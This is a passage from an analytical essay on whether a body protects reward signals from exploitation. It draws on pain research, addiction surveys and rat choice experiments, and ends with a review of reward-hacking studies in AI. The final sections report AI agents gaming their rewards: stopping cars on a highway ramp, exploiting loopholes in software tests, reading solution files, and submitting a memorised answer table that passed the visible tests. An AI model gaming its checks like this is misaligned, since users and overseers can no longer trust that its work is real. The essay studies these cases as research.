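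Kolodny and colleagues ask why pain has to hurt. A self-driving car could avoid danger if its reward function penalised danger. In humans, a reflex already pulls the hand away from a flame, and learning to avoid flames in future seems to need only information. They propose that the hurting is a cost that keeps signals inside the brain honest.

The signals here are bids for control of behaviour. Suppose you are reaching into a bramble for blackberries. One process in your brain promotes reaching further, while another promotes pulling back. Kolodny and colleagues call these processes actors. To take control, an actor must first give up some of its confidence, and you feel this loss as pain. Every actor must give up the same amount, but each has its own supply, which good outcomes increase and bad ones reduce. If reaching through thorns keeps producing scratches and no berries, the actor behind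 that plan will eventually have too little confidence left to take control.

They suggest that this happens in the loops connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions. In mice, these loops run through about 50 distinct anatomical areas. The theory, which is still unconfirmed, predicts that neuroscientists will find a record of each actor's confidence there, separate from the reward signals, and that pain will deplete it.

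The proposal draws on the handicap principle, so the criticism by Számadó and colleagues applies to it. Charging all actors equally is like the flat charge on the begging chick, and doesn't by itself favour accurate plans. The accounts favour them, because an actor with a poor record has less to spend. I think the theory still holds if we treat pain as part of a trade-off between acting now and being able to act later.

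Kolodny and colleagues' account of pain gives less support to embodiment than it might seem to. They say pain doesn't necessarily work better than a damage signal wired directly to suppress the plan responsible. Evolution may have arrived at pain and then been unable to leave it behind. Moreover, pain of this kind discourages overconfidence, which is a different problem from exploitation. The honesty they describe concerns whether an actor's confidence is justified. Someone who expects a drug to feel good may be right, so an actor promoting the plan to take it could bid honestly and win.

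### Brand's artificial pain system

Pain normally prevents a lot of harm. People born unable to feel it suffer extensive tissue damage and have much shorter lives, according to *The Consciousness of Pain*. Partial loss is dangerous too. Gwern describes the Marsili family, whose members feel pain only briefly because of a genetic mutation and have accumulated broken bones and scars.

Leprosy can cause a similar loss of sensation later in life by damaging nerves. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients in India, concluded that most of their ulcers and missing fingers and toes resulted from this loss, rather than from the disease itself making the flesh decay. The International Leprosy Association credits him with the idea that infection causes the loss of fingers and toes, and that doctors can therefore prevent it.

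Brand then tried to replace the missing signal with computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger in real time, according to Gwern's summary of his account. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the system also gave electric shocks, Brand saw patients switch it off, do the dangerous thing, and switch it on again.

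As for the cost condition, the first version gave patients information but imposed no penalty. The second added a shock, but also a switch that let patients avoid it with little effort. A patient who wanted to finish a dangerous task then had to weigh it only against the effort of using the switch, rather than against the shock.

The evidence is limited to one surgeon's recollections, and Gwern's summary does not give the number of patients or how often they disabled the system. The comparison with natural pain is also imperfect. A shock from a machine may be less unpleasant than a real burn or harder to associate with the injury, and a patient may have learned to distrust a device that gave false alarms. Later researchers have continued to work on sensing. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a glove with pressure and temperature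 sensors, then on trial at a hospital in New Delhi. Better sensors would help with false alarms, but not with patients who understand a warning and carry on.

Brand's patients had bodies, needs and a great deal to lose, and the shocks were physical. But unlike people with ordinary pain, they could switch the shocks off, so their case does not show that only living tissue can produce effective pain.

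### Painkillers and the limits of access

One objection is that people can switch off natural pain too. Kolodny and colleagues write that people can't abolish pain entirely "except by artificial (e.g., pharmacological or surgical) means", but that exception is large. Brand put US spending on pain relief at $63 billion a year in the early 1990s.

Some of these methods remove the unpleasantness of pain but leave the information it carries. Gwern quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says that patients given morphine after pain has begun commonly report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. Patients say much the same after surgeons remove the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, to treat severe chronic pain. The sensors in the skin still work, and the person still knows that something hurts. Both treatments act later in the pathway, on whatever makes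 the sensation unpleasant.

Pain relief can have consequences like those of Brand's switch. *The Consciousness of Pain* cites faster joint damage in osteoarthritis patients who take anti-inflammatory drugs, as would be expected if pain had been protecting the joint. The association is weak evidence by itself, because patients whose joints are worsening quickly may also take more of the drugs.

Not all pain relief is exploitation. During an operation, pain gives the patient no information that the surgeon doesn't already have, and chronic pain often continues when there is no injury left to protect. Painkillers become a form of tampering when someone uses them to escape the signal while the damage it should prevent goes on, as when an athlete takes an injection to play on an injured knee.

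I find the reply mostly convincing. Natural pain and Brand's shocks differ more in how easily the person can turn them off than in their substrate. Before modern drugs and surgery, hardly anyone could reach the relevant part of the path, so the pain was nearly unavoidable. But the body still contributed to the protection by keeping that part of the path out of reach. Some of that protection remains, because a painkiller takes time to work, wears off and usually has to come from someone else, so it is less convenient than a switch on a glove.

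A designer who wants a robot to avoid damage can use this arrangement without reproducing pain. The penalty should come soon after the damage, and disabling it should be at least as hard for the robot as avoiding the damage. A robot that can unplug its damage sensor with its own gripper has the same flaw as Brand's system, which its wearers could switch off.

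## Using humans as the test case: electrodes, drugs, pornography and games

People tamper with pleasure as well as pain, and the sceptical view rests largely on how often they do it. Human bodies have all six properties described in the first section, so one person who gives up food, health or family for a fake reward is enough to show that a body doesn't guarantee protection. Measuring how much a body helps is harder, because we need to know where each fake reward enters the reward path, what share of the people exposed to it lose control, and what other rewards they could have chosen.

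In this section, "capture" means a loss of control in which a person or animal keeps returning to a fake reward and neglects things it needs as a result. Exploitation is much broader. Someone who drinks a diet cola has exploited a taste reward but may not be harmed by it. Surveys usually measure capture through diagnoses such as dependence, which match this definition only roughly.

### Electrodes in rats and people

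The most extreme cases of capture involve electric current in the brain. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University put electrodes into the septal area of rats' brains and noticed that the rats kept returning to where they had received current. The rats then learned to press a lever for short bursts of it. Researchers have since found this effect, called brain stimulation reward, in every vertebrate species they have tested, including humans.

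Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus will press a lever for current several thousand times an hour for days. The current enters the reward path after the senses and the gut, so it bypasses their checks. Rats put up with stronger shocks for the current than for food. When researchers offered both together for a limited time each day, rats gave up food to the point of starvation.

The time limit makes the starvation result less general. Rats that stopped to eat lost some of their daily access to current, and they could not make up a missed meal later. They evidently preferred current to food when both were available, but they might have eaten enough to live if they had had food all day.

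Capture also depends on where the electrode sits. Olds let rats press a lever for 48 hours. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until exhausted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon, further forward in the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Many animals that work to switch a current on will also work to switch it off.

Rats never get full from electrical brain stimulation as they do from food, but they don't build up a hunger for it either. This may partly explain why they respond weakly at the start of a session until they get a free burst of current. A recurring need such as hunger therefore both ends each meal and starts the search for the next one.

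The human evidence is much thinner. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient known as B-19, who reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and pleaded for a few more turns whenever staff took the stimulator away. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who could stimulate her own brain at home. She spent entire days doing so, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current.

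Heath was trying to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual, and ethicists have condemned early brain stimulation experiments as dubious even by the standards of their time. The ethical problem also weakens the evidence, since a psychiatric patient in such a study may say what the experimenter hopes to hear. Each report describes a single patient, and doctors are more likely to publish a case like the woman's than one in which nothing much happened. The two cases make it credible that electrode stimulation can take over a person's behavior, but we can't estimate from them how many people it would affect this way.

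### How many drug users become dependent

Drugs also act on the brain directly, and so many people have tried them that surveys can estimate the share who become dependent. Two papers used the same survey, which interviewed 43,093 American adults in 2001–2002 and 34,653 of them again about three years later. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine*, Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010) estimated the lifetime chance of becoming dependent among everyone who had ever used a substance. Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects such research, quotes the paper's estimates for the ten years after first use. In *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users of Alcohol, Nicotine, Cannabis*, Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016) estimated how many people who had used a substance in the past year were dependent in that year.

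| Substance | Ever-users dependent within ten years | Ever-users dependent at some time in life | Past-year users currently dependent | Weekly users currently dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 23.9% | 49.9% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 17.0% |

Over their lifetimes, most people who try nicotine become dependent on it, while most who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis do not. Half of the people who became dependent on cocaine did so within about 4 years of first use, compared with 5 years for cannabis, 13 for alcohol and 27 for nicotine. A study that stopped after ten years would have found about the same rate of dependence for nicotine and cocaine, although the lifetime rate for nicotine is three times as high.

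Estimates of how addictive a drug is depend as much on which users are counted as on the drug itself. Counting everyone who ever tried a drug includes people who tried it only once, and Cougle and colleagues argue that this makes cannabis look less addictive than it is, because so much cannabis use is experimental. Counting only weekly users excludes the experimenters but selects for people who are already dependent, since dependence is one reason to use a drug every week. The cocaine figure for weekly users is also uncertain because it is based on only 58 people, 29 of whom were dependent.

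Ever-users are the better denominator for studying what happens to a creature that comes across an exploit, and weekly users are better for studying what happens once the exploit has become a habit. A single year understates the risk for weekly users, since 33.5% of the weekly smokers who were not dependent at the first interview developed dependence later.

Heroin was not among the four substances, but the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) has studied people who first tried it one to two years before an interview. It found that 13.4% were dependent (*Substance Use and Dependence Following Initiation of Alcohol or Illicit Drug Use*, 2008), compared with 5.8% for marijuana and 3.2% for alcohol (*New Findings on Substance Use and Dependence Following Initiation of Alcohol*). Under 20% of new heroin users were still taking the drug without being dependent,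 according to a newsletter's summary of the SAMHSA figures (*Small Percentage of Drug Users Dependent One Year After First Use*), so at least two-thirds had not used it in the past year.

More recent figures also suggest that many people stop. In SAMHSA's 2024 survey, 14.7% of respondents had ever used cocaine, 1.5% had used it in the past year and 0.6% in the past month. About nine in ten of those who had ever tried it had therefore not used it for at least a year. But some of them may have been dependent and recovered, and household surveys miss people who have died of an overdose. These surveys probably make drugs look somewhat less dangerous than they are.

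### The toll, and why estimates disagree

*Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders*, a review, estimates that 296 million people used psychoactive drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2021. Only about 13% of them had a drug use disorder, but that is still 39.5 million people. The review attributes about 600,000 deaths a year to these drugs and about 2.6 million to alcohol, which is 4.7% of all deaths worldwide.

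Death counts, however, measure harm rather than capture. A teenager who dies in a car crash after his first night of drinking is counted although he was never dependent, while a smoker may be dependent for forty years before he appears in the statistics.

Even counts of people with a disorder can differ widely. The same review puts the number of people with alcohol use disorders at about 400 million, while *Global substance use disorders burden from 1990 to 2021* puts it at 111 million in 2021. For other drugs, the review gives the lower figure, 39.5 million compared with 53 million. Gaps that large probably reflect different definitions and methods rather than chance sampling errors.

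*Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports an older American survey in which about 15% of alcohol users and 32% of tobacco users had become dependent, compared with 22.7% and 67.5% in the table. The survey covered people aged 15 to 54 and used an earlier edition of the psychiatric manual. Half of nicotine dependence cases take more than about 27 years to appear, so many of the smokers surveyed may not have become dependent yet.

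SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* reports that 129.1 million people aged 12 or over in the United States drank alcohol in the past month. Addiction Policy Forum, using the same survey, reports that 25.7 million had an alcohol use disorder. More people drink over a year than in a given month, so at most about a fifth of the year's drinkers had a disorder.

### Heavy use is not the same as exploitation

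Measuring how much people use cannot replace these diagnoses. Cougle and colleagues found that only 15.1% of daily drinkers and 18.8% of daily cannabis users met the criteria for dependence, which include impaired control, continued use despite harm, tolerance and withdrawal.

Two of the diagnostic criteria, tolerance and withdrawal, are changes in how the body responds to a drug, and a patient can develop both while taking a painkiller exactly as prescribed. So a diagnosis may include people whose behaviour shows no capture, and may miss a person who has arranged a comfortable life around a drug.

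Counting rewards has a more basic flaw with sex and games, because frequent rewards may be legitimate. A person who eats three meals a day gets a lot of reward from real food.

### Pornography and compulsive sexual behaviour

Pornography enters the reward path through the eyes, so every later check could in principle catch it. The usual measure of capture is compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which the World Health Organization added to its diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, as an impulse control disorder. The diagnosis covers sexual behaviour of any kind, including affairs and paid sex, so its prevalence doesn't show how common compulsive pornography use is.

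Early researchers counted sexual acts. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment* reports that Alfred Kinsey, who surveyed American men in the 1930s and 1940s, found that 7.6% of those under 30 had had more than seven orgasms a week for at least five years. Later researchers adopted this cut-off as a sign of compulsion, and 12.1% of a sample of more than 8,000 German men exceeded it. Another study set the cut-off at sex with a partner at least four times a week for a year. By that standard, both members of a happily married couple could be classed as having a disorder, although they are earning the reward for sex with a partner just as they should.

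Asking about distress or loss of control gives different numbers. Dickenson, Gleason and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of Distress Associated With Difficulty Controlling Sexual Urges, Feelings, and Behaviors*, found that 10.3% of men and 7.0% of women in a representative American sample reported clinically relevant distress or impairment from sexual urges and behaviour they had difficulty controlling. *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* cites a study of 4,633 people from the general German population in which 4.9% of men and 3.0% of women met the criteria for compulsive sexual behaviour disorder at some time in their lives. In a different German sample, the share of men who exceeded Kinsey's cut-off was more than twice as high.

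Estimates of how common compulsive sexual behavior is also depend on how researchers find their participants. Grant, Boutouis and colleagues (2025) recruited 296 adults online for *Compulsive sexual behavior disorder* and classified 10.8% as probable cases. *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* reports figures of around 20% in most studies that used convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit). People with sexual worries may be more eager than others to answer a survey about sex.

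The number of people classified as high-risk also depends on the questionnaire's cut-off, since a lower one would include more people based on the same answers. *Compulsive sexual behavior disorder and paraphilic disorders in a large Brazilian community* classified 5.4% of 5,227 volunteers as high-risk because they scored above 50 on a 19-item scale. That cut-off was about two standard deviations above the average of 30.4, given a standard deviation of 9.7.

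In *International Sex Survey*, Bőthe, Koós and colleagues (2021) set out to improve on this by using a common design across 45 countries. Researchers later used answers from 82,243 participants to validate the scale used in the Brazilian study. A shared scale makes countries easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what score indicates a disorder.

*Is Compulsive Sexual Behavior Different in Women Compared to Men?* gives the figure closest to the sceptic's example. Bőthe and others studied 14,006 people who had watched pornography in the past year and identified 7.4% as frequent users with problems. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, so the 7.4% is the size of one group, not the share of people above a fixed score. Only 30% of the participants were women, and since men generally report more compulsive sexual behaviour, a balanced sample might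 have given a lower figure.

None of these numbers measures exploitation, because the other 92.6% were also getting sexual reward from pictures. Pornography can therefore exploit the reward signals of nearly everyone who watches it, even if it captures fewer than one in ten.

### Games

Games are the sceptic's weakest example, because it is often unclear whether they fake anything. Whether a video game exploits the rewards for curiosity and mastery depends on what those rewards are meant to track. If they exist to make us explore and practise, a hard puzzle may not exploit them, because solving it takes both. A game that gives the player coins and fanfares for pressing one button looks more like exploitation, because it requires little of either. Playing with friends online is also real social contact, even in a fictional setting.

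The ICD-11 defines gaming disorder by its effects. The player has impaired control over gaming, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences. The pattern should cause significant impairment and normally last at least a year. Long hours of play aren't enough for a diagnosis, so a professional player who practises all day may not have the disorder.

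This definition identifies capture reasonably well, but it doesn't specify what has captured the player. Someone who plays all night to avoid thinking about a failed exam may be escaping an unpleasant signal more than seeking a pleasant one. We would therefore need further evidence before using the prevalence of gaming disorder as a rate of reward exploitation.

### What rats choose when they have a choice

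In most early drug experiments, a rat sat in a bare chamber with a lever that delivered a drug and had little else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) added a second lever. One lever gave an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, the rats sampled each lever twice and then made eight choices, getting only the reward they chose each time. 94% of the rats preferred saccharin.

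The team tried to make the rats prefer cocaine by raising its dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They also delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, so that it arrived after the drug took effect. Neither change reversed the rats' preference for saccharin. Thirst didn't explain this preference, since the rats chose cocaine over plain water.

Heavy earlier cocaine use made surprisingly little difference to what the rats preferred. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day, an escalation that resembles addiction. When saccharin became available, they too came to prefer it. Ten other rats could take as much cocaine as they liked for an hour immediately before choosing, and they also switched to saccharin.

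Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, pooled five years of such experiments from the same laboratory. Only 16 of 184 rats, or 8.7%, preferred cocaine. Even among the rats with the heaviest past use, fewer than 15% did.

They also measured how strong the preference was by raising the number of lever presses needed for sweet water, while cocaine always took two. Rats chose sweet water and cocaine equally often when sweet water took about eight times as many presses. At 16 times as many, 10 of 11 rats that had previously preferred sweet water switched to cocaine. This fits the cost condition from the previous section, because the drug had become no better, but the alternative took too much work.

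How hard an animal works for a drug can be a poor guide to how much it values the drug. In a separate test, Cantin and colleagues raised the number of presses required for each successive reward until the rat gave up. Rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, yet the same rats chose sweet water when they had to pick one. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it is a stimulant, which makes rats press more. With a ten-minute pause after each reward, the rats worked about equally hard for both and still chose sweet water.

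*Sugar addiction*, a 2016 review, interprets the evidence differently. It concludes that the motivation for sugar is weaker than for cocaine or heroin, based largely on experiments in which animals work for one reward at a time. The stimulant effect may explain the cocaine results, but it is a less obvious explanation for the heroin results.

The choice experiments also seem to conflict with older ones in which rats gave up food for cocaine until they starved. Cocaine suppresses appetite as it builds up in the body, and the newer experiments left ten minutes between choices, which let most of the stimulant effect of each dose wear off. Cantin and colleagues came to think the pause was unnecessary, since most rats chose not to keep taking the drug. But eight spaced choices a day is a gentler test than unlimited access, under which rodents and monkeys have taken stimulants to the point of severe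 weight loss and death.

### Did the body protect them, or the alternative?

The rats took cocaine when only the cocaine lever was available, but usually didn't when they could press a lever for saccharin instead. Each rat had the same body in both cases, so the alternative made the difference. Bodily need can't have contributed much, because the rats in most of these experiments were neither hungry nor thirsty, and saccharin contains no calories.

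Saccharin is also a fake reward, because it tastes sweet but provides no calories. These rats chose it over a drug that tampers with the reward circuits, so it would be odd to count their choice as a preference for genuine reward. Lenoir and colleagues did find the same preference with real sugar at a matching strength. A genuine reward can evidently compete with cocaine, but saccharin competed just as well in this setting.

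Hunger may add some protection. Cantin and colleagues restricted the food of eight rats that preferred sweet water. These rats chose saccharin and cocaine equally often when saccharin took about 5.5 times as many lever presses. With a 10% sugar solution in place of saccharin, the figure rose to 10.6, which the researchers attribute to the calories. But Lenoir and colleagues had matched their saccharin with a solution of only 4% sugar, so the 10% solution probably tasted sweeter too, and we can't tell how much of the rise came from calories and how much from taste. Three hungry rats that preferred cocaine still preferred it when offered sugar.

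An advocate of embodiment could fairly point out that a body makes other activities rewarding. A creature with a tongue, a stomach and a need for company has many things to do besides pressing a lever, while a program with a single reward has nothing to distract it from a fake one. But this protection comes from having several competing rewards, and a programmer can give software several rewards without giving it a body.

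Company may draw rats away from drugs as effectively as sweetness does. In 2018, Marco Venniro and others reported that rats given a choice between a drug and contact with another rat mostly chose the other rat. In the older and more famous Rat Park experiments, rats living together in a large enclosure drank less morphine solution than rats in isolated cages. Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results. The original experiments also changed space, company and activity together, so even a successful replication would not show which of these mattered.

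The closest human counterpart is a survey of American soldiers by Lee Robins and co-workers. According to Cantin and colleagues, about 90% of the veterans who had used heroin chronically in Vietnam, some of whom were physically dependent, stopped when they came home and did not start again. They had the same bodies in both places, so the difference must have been in their circumstances. But several circumstances changed at once. In Vietnam, heroin had been cheap and easy to get, the war was frightening, and there was little else to do. The survey is therefore good evidence that surroundings matter, but weak evidence that having alternatives mattered more than the price of heroin or the end of the fighting.

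Cantin and colleagues favour a different explanation for both the rats and the soldiers, which is that most individuals are resilient and only a minority can become addicted. They mention that fewer than 10% of people who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease come to overuse them compulsively, even after years of treatment. But they concede that most people who try cocaine may escape addiction only because they never use it heavily enough.

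Resilience can explain only part of the rats' preference for sweet water over cocaine. In the paper's own experiment, rats that had preferred sweet water switched to cocaine when sweet water took 16 times as much effort to get. The 16 rats that chose cocaine when both took equal effort suggest that individual differences are real, but the other rats' resistance depended on how much effort it required.

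The risk of dependence also varies from person to person. Among weekly drinkers who were not yet dependent, Cougle and colleagues found that those with a depressive disorder had 1.4 times the odds of becoming dependent by the second interview. Perhaps depressed people find other activities less rewarding, which would make this another case of weak alternatives. But depression might also make alcohol more valuable as relief, or share a cause with dependence, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the association alone.

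### How far the human record goes

A physical body is not enough to protect reward signals from exploitation. Rats can keep stimulating their brains through electrodes even with food in front of them, and about two-thirds of people who use nicotine eventually become dependent on it. Redefining addiction is unlikely to eliminate all of these cases.

Humans also have no typical addiction rate that could be applied to a machine. Estimates of the share of users who become addicted range from 5.9% for cannabis over ten years to 67.5% for nicotine over a lifetime, and they also vary with the diagnosis and the group counted. The point where an artificial reward enters the reward pathway doesn't explain this range, because nicotine and cocaine both act on the brain, yet the lifetime figure for nicotine is three times as high. Arguments that "people get addicted" or "most users are fine" therefore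 depend on the drug, the definition of addiction and the group of users chosen.

We cannot tell from these surveys how much protection a body gives, because everyone in them has one. The figure for cannabis might be low because the body resists it well, because the drug is weak, or because users have plenty of other things to do. The figure for nicotine might have been even higher if smoking didn't make people cough.

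## Separating the effect of the body from search power and access

Humans exploit their own reward signals, so having a body isn't enough to prevent exploitation, but it may still reduce it. Similarly, people wearing seat belts still die in crashes, and we can only tell whether the belts help by looking at similar crashes without them.

The human record shows only how often agents with bodies exploit their reward signals, not how often otherwise identical agents without bodies would. If the rates were 60% and 90%, the body would prevent a third of the exploitation, but someone who saw only the 60% figure might conclude that the body was useless.

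The case for embodiment has a similar gap. Wild animals mostly eat and mate instead of faking their rewards, but they also have few drugs, no electrodes and little ability to search for either. We can't tell from their behaviour how much their bodies protect their reward signals.

To separate these influences, let E(b, a, s) be the rate of exploitation among agents with body b, access a and search power s. Then

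- effect of access = E(b, high access, s) − E(b, low access, s)
- effect of search = E(b, a, high search) − E(b, a, low search)
- effect of the body = E(no body, a, s) − E(body, a, s)

Each comparison changes the body, search power or access, and keeps the other two the same. Drugs provide rough evidence on access, and experiments on software provide better evidence on both access and search power. Evidence on the body's effect is much harder to find.

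### The same body with a stronger drug

Coca leaf and crack both deliver cocaine to a human body, but at very different speeds. *Erythroxylum in Focus*, a review of the plants that include coca, reports that the leaf contains 0.1–0.9% cocaine and that a traditional chewer consumes about 60 grams of leaf a day. The daily total can therefore be large, between 60 and 540 milligrams of cocaine, but the body absorbs it gradually and only in part, and the peak concentration in the blood is about 50 times lower than after taking isolated cocaine.

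Two other reviews, *Cocaine* and *Gastrointestinal complications of cocaine use*, give figures for the faster routes:

| Route | Speed | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Snorted powder | Effects begin in 5–10 minutes | 15–30 or 30–60 minutes, depending on the review |
| Smoked crack | Reaches the brain's circulation in 6–8 seconds; effects peak in 1–3 minutes | 5–15 minutes |
| Injection | Peaks in the blood within seconds | Not given |

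The risk of addiction seems to follow the same order. A World Health Organization expert committee concluded that traditional chewing and coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks. WOLA, an advocacy group, quotes the scientific review behind that decision as finding that the leaf is "not associated with significant dependence or abuse potential". At the other extreme, *Concurrent crack and powder cocaine users from Sao Paulo* associates crack with a high risk of dependence. It also reports that a drug's potential for abuse generally rises with how much of it reaches the brain and how fast.

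The difference between crack and powder cocaine probably comes more from how fast the drug acts than from how much of it the body absorbs. *Cocaine* reports that the body absorbs more than 90% of the drug when a person smokes it and roughly 80% when they snort it. That gap is small compared with the difference in speed, since smoked cocaine acts within seconds and snorted cocaine takes minutes.

Comparing crack, powder cocaine and coca leaf does not isolate the effect of how fast the drug is delivered. People who smoke crack may differ from those who snort powder in income, health or earlier drug use. Custom shapes how people chew coca in the Andes, and the leaf contains other alkaloids that may make its effects milder. A stricter test would give the same people the same dose at different delivery speeds.

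Opium has a similar history. Raw opium is roughly a tenth morphine. By the usual estimates, heroin is two to three times as potent as morphine by weight, and fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent. Potency measures how little of a drug is needed for a given effect, so fentanyl isn't necessarily 100 times as rewarding or addictive. But a potent drug is easier to get, because a small package holds many doses. Heroin and fentanyl also enter the brain faster than morphine, which should make them more addictive if opioids follow the same pattern as cocaine.

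Hardly any users of cocaine or opioids discovered the drugs themselves. A German student, Albert Niemann, isolated cocaine in 1860, and manufacturers then put it into coca wine and Coca-Cola, according to *The Health Effect of Psychostimulants*. Chemists isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century, first made heroin from it in 1874 and synthesised fentanyl around 1960. People who could never have made these drugs can still buy them. Limited search power therefore protects an individual only until somebody else finds the exploit and shares it.

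The WHO committee's decision reflects this. Despite its mild view of chewing coca leaf, the committee recommended keeping the leaf under strict international control, and it raised concerns about how easily and profitably people can turn it into cocaine, which is much more dangerous.

The body still affects which ways of taking cocaine are dangerous. When someone chews coca leaf, the mouth and gut absorb the drug slowly, so its peak level in the blood stays low. Snorted cocaine narrows the blood vessels in the nose and so delays its own absorption. Smoking avoids both obstacles because the lungs pass the drug into the blood within seconds.

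### The arithmetic of search

A simple formula shows why the amount of searching matters so much. If a fraction f of the available strategies are profitable fakes, and an agent tries n strategies independently at random, its chance of finding at least one fake is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose one strategy in 100,000 is a profitable fake (f = 0.00001). A thousand tries give about a 1% chance of finding one, and a million give about a 99.995% chance. A person who tried one new strategy every day for 60 years would have about a 20% chance. But if a million people each tried one strategy and told the others what they found, they would almost certainly all end up with a fake.

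A body can slow the search for ways to exploit a reward signal. At one try a minute, a million tries take nearly two years of nonstop running. A simulator that runs a thousand tries a second finishes them in about 17 minutes.

Having only one life can limit the search even more. If each try also has a probability d of killing the agent, its chance of ever finding a fake is about

f / (f + d)

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit and a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing the agent, the agent has at most about a 1% chance of finding an exploit before it dies, however long it would otherwise have lived. This limit no longer applies if a programmer can restart the agent with its memory intact, or if other agents can learn from its attempts.

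These formulas assume that each try is an independent random draw, which is rarely true. A learner that keeps trying small variations on one strategy may learn little more from a thousand tries than from one. But a strategy that partly works can lead to a better one, so the learner may find a fake much faster than the formulas predict.

The most important omission is planning. An agent that understands how a battery gauge works doesn't have to try strategies at random. It can work out, without touching the sensor's wires, that connecting a fresh cell to them would raise the reading. For this agent, f should be the share of fakes among the strategies it chooses to try, which might be one in two. Two tries would then give a 75% chance of hitting at least one fake. Planning also weakens the protection that comes from having only one life, because the agent can reject fatal strategies without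 testing them.

### More capable agents on the same task

Researchers can vary search power in software. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the setting. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse at what the reward was meant to encourage, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

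One of the traffic simulations rewarded high average speed as a substitute for short journeys. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This left the passengers on the ramp stuck, but it raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway moved faster.

Later experiments with language models had more mixed results. The clearest increases in exploitation came when researchers gave the same underlying model more training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model to pass software tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that counts as equal to any answer. The model's pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around training step 100 and then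 fell to 12%, while the share of its solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones rose to about 65%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, the exploitation rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The survey describes this evidence as suggestive. It does not infer a general effect of model size from other comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting and design.

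Exploitation can also fall as models grow. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exploitation rate with an improved reward fell from 25.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model to 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter one, but increasing model size did not solve the problem when the reward was less reliable. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation on programming problems declined as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks.

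That possibility is realistic. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, and gave them ways to cheat, such as a file containing the solution. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. Each model played only ten games at each level of difficulty, so the individual rates are rough, but the pattern fits the cost condition, because a harder game takes more effort to win honestly but no more effort to cheat at.

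A falling score may also measure something other than exploitation. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all did very well on the visible tests, while stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Most of the gap between the two scores came from programs whose parts did not work together, and deliberate exploits were rare. The smaller gap for stronger models is therefore good evidence that they write better programs, but weak evidence that they exploit less.

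In one of the rare exploits, an agent building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) first wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it compared candidates only on the visible tests. More searching did not reliably help elsewhere either. The typical gap between visible and hidden scores remained above zero, and the worst gaps often grew.

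These results conflict less if we consider that greater capability makes it easier both to fake reward and to earn it honestly, so exploitation can increase or decrease. In the traffic simulation, stopping cars on the ramp earned more reward than driving well, so a better agent had more reason to do it. In SpecBench, a correct program passes every test, so an agent that can easily write one gains nothing by cheating. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained was an intermediate case. Honest solutions could earn full reward, but the model often couldn't find them, and the loopholes were easier.

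If nobody can alter the reward code, a homeostatic reward is more like the programming tests, because a false reading of a full battery earns no more than a full charge. Making a robot better at finding its dock should then reduce its incentive to fake the reading. This advantage comes from the reward having a maximum that real charging can reach, so it doesn't require a body.

### The same model with different access

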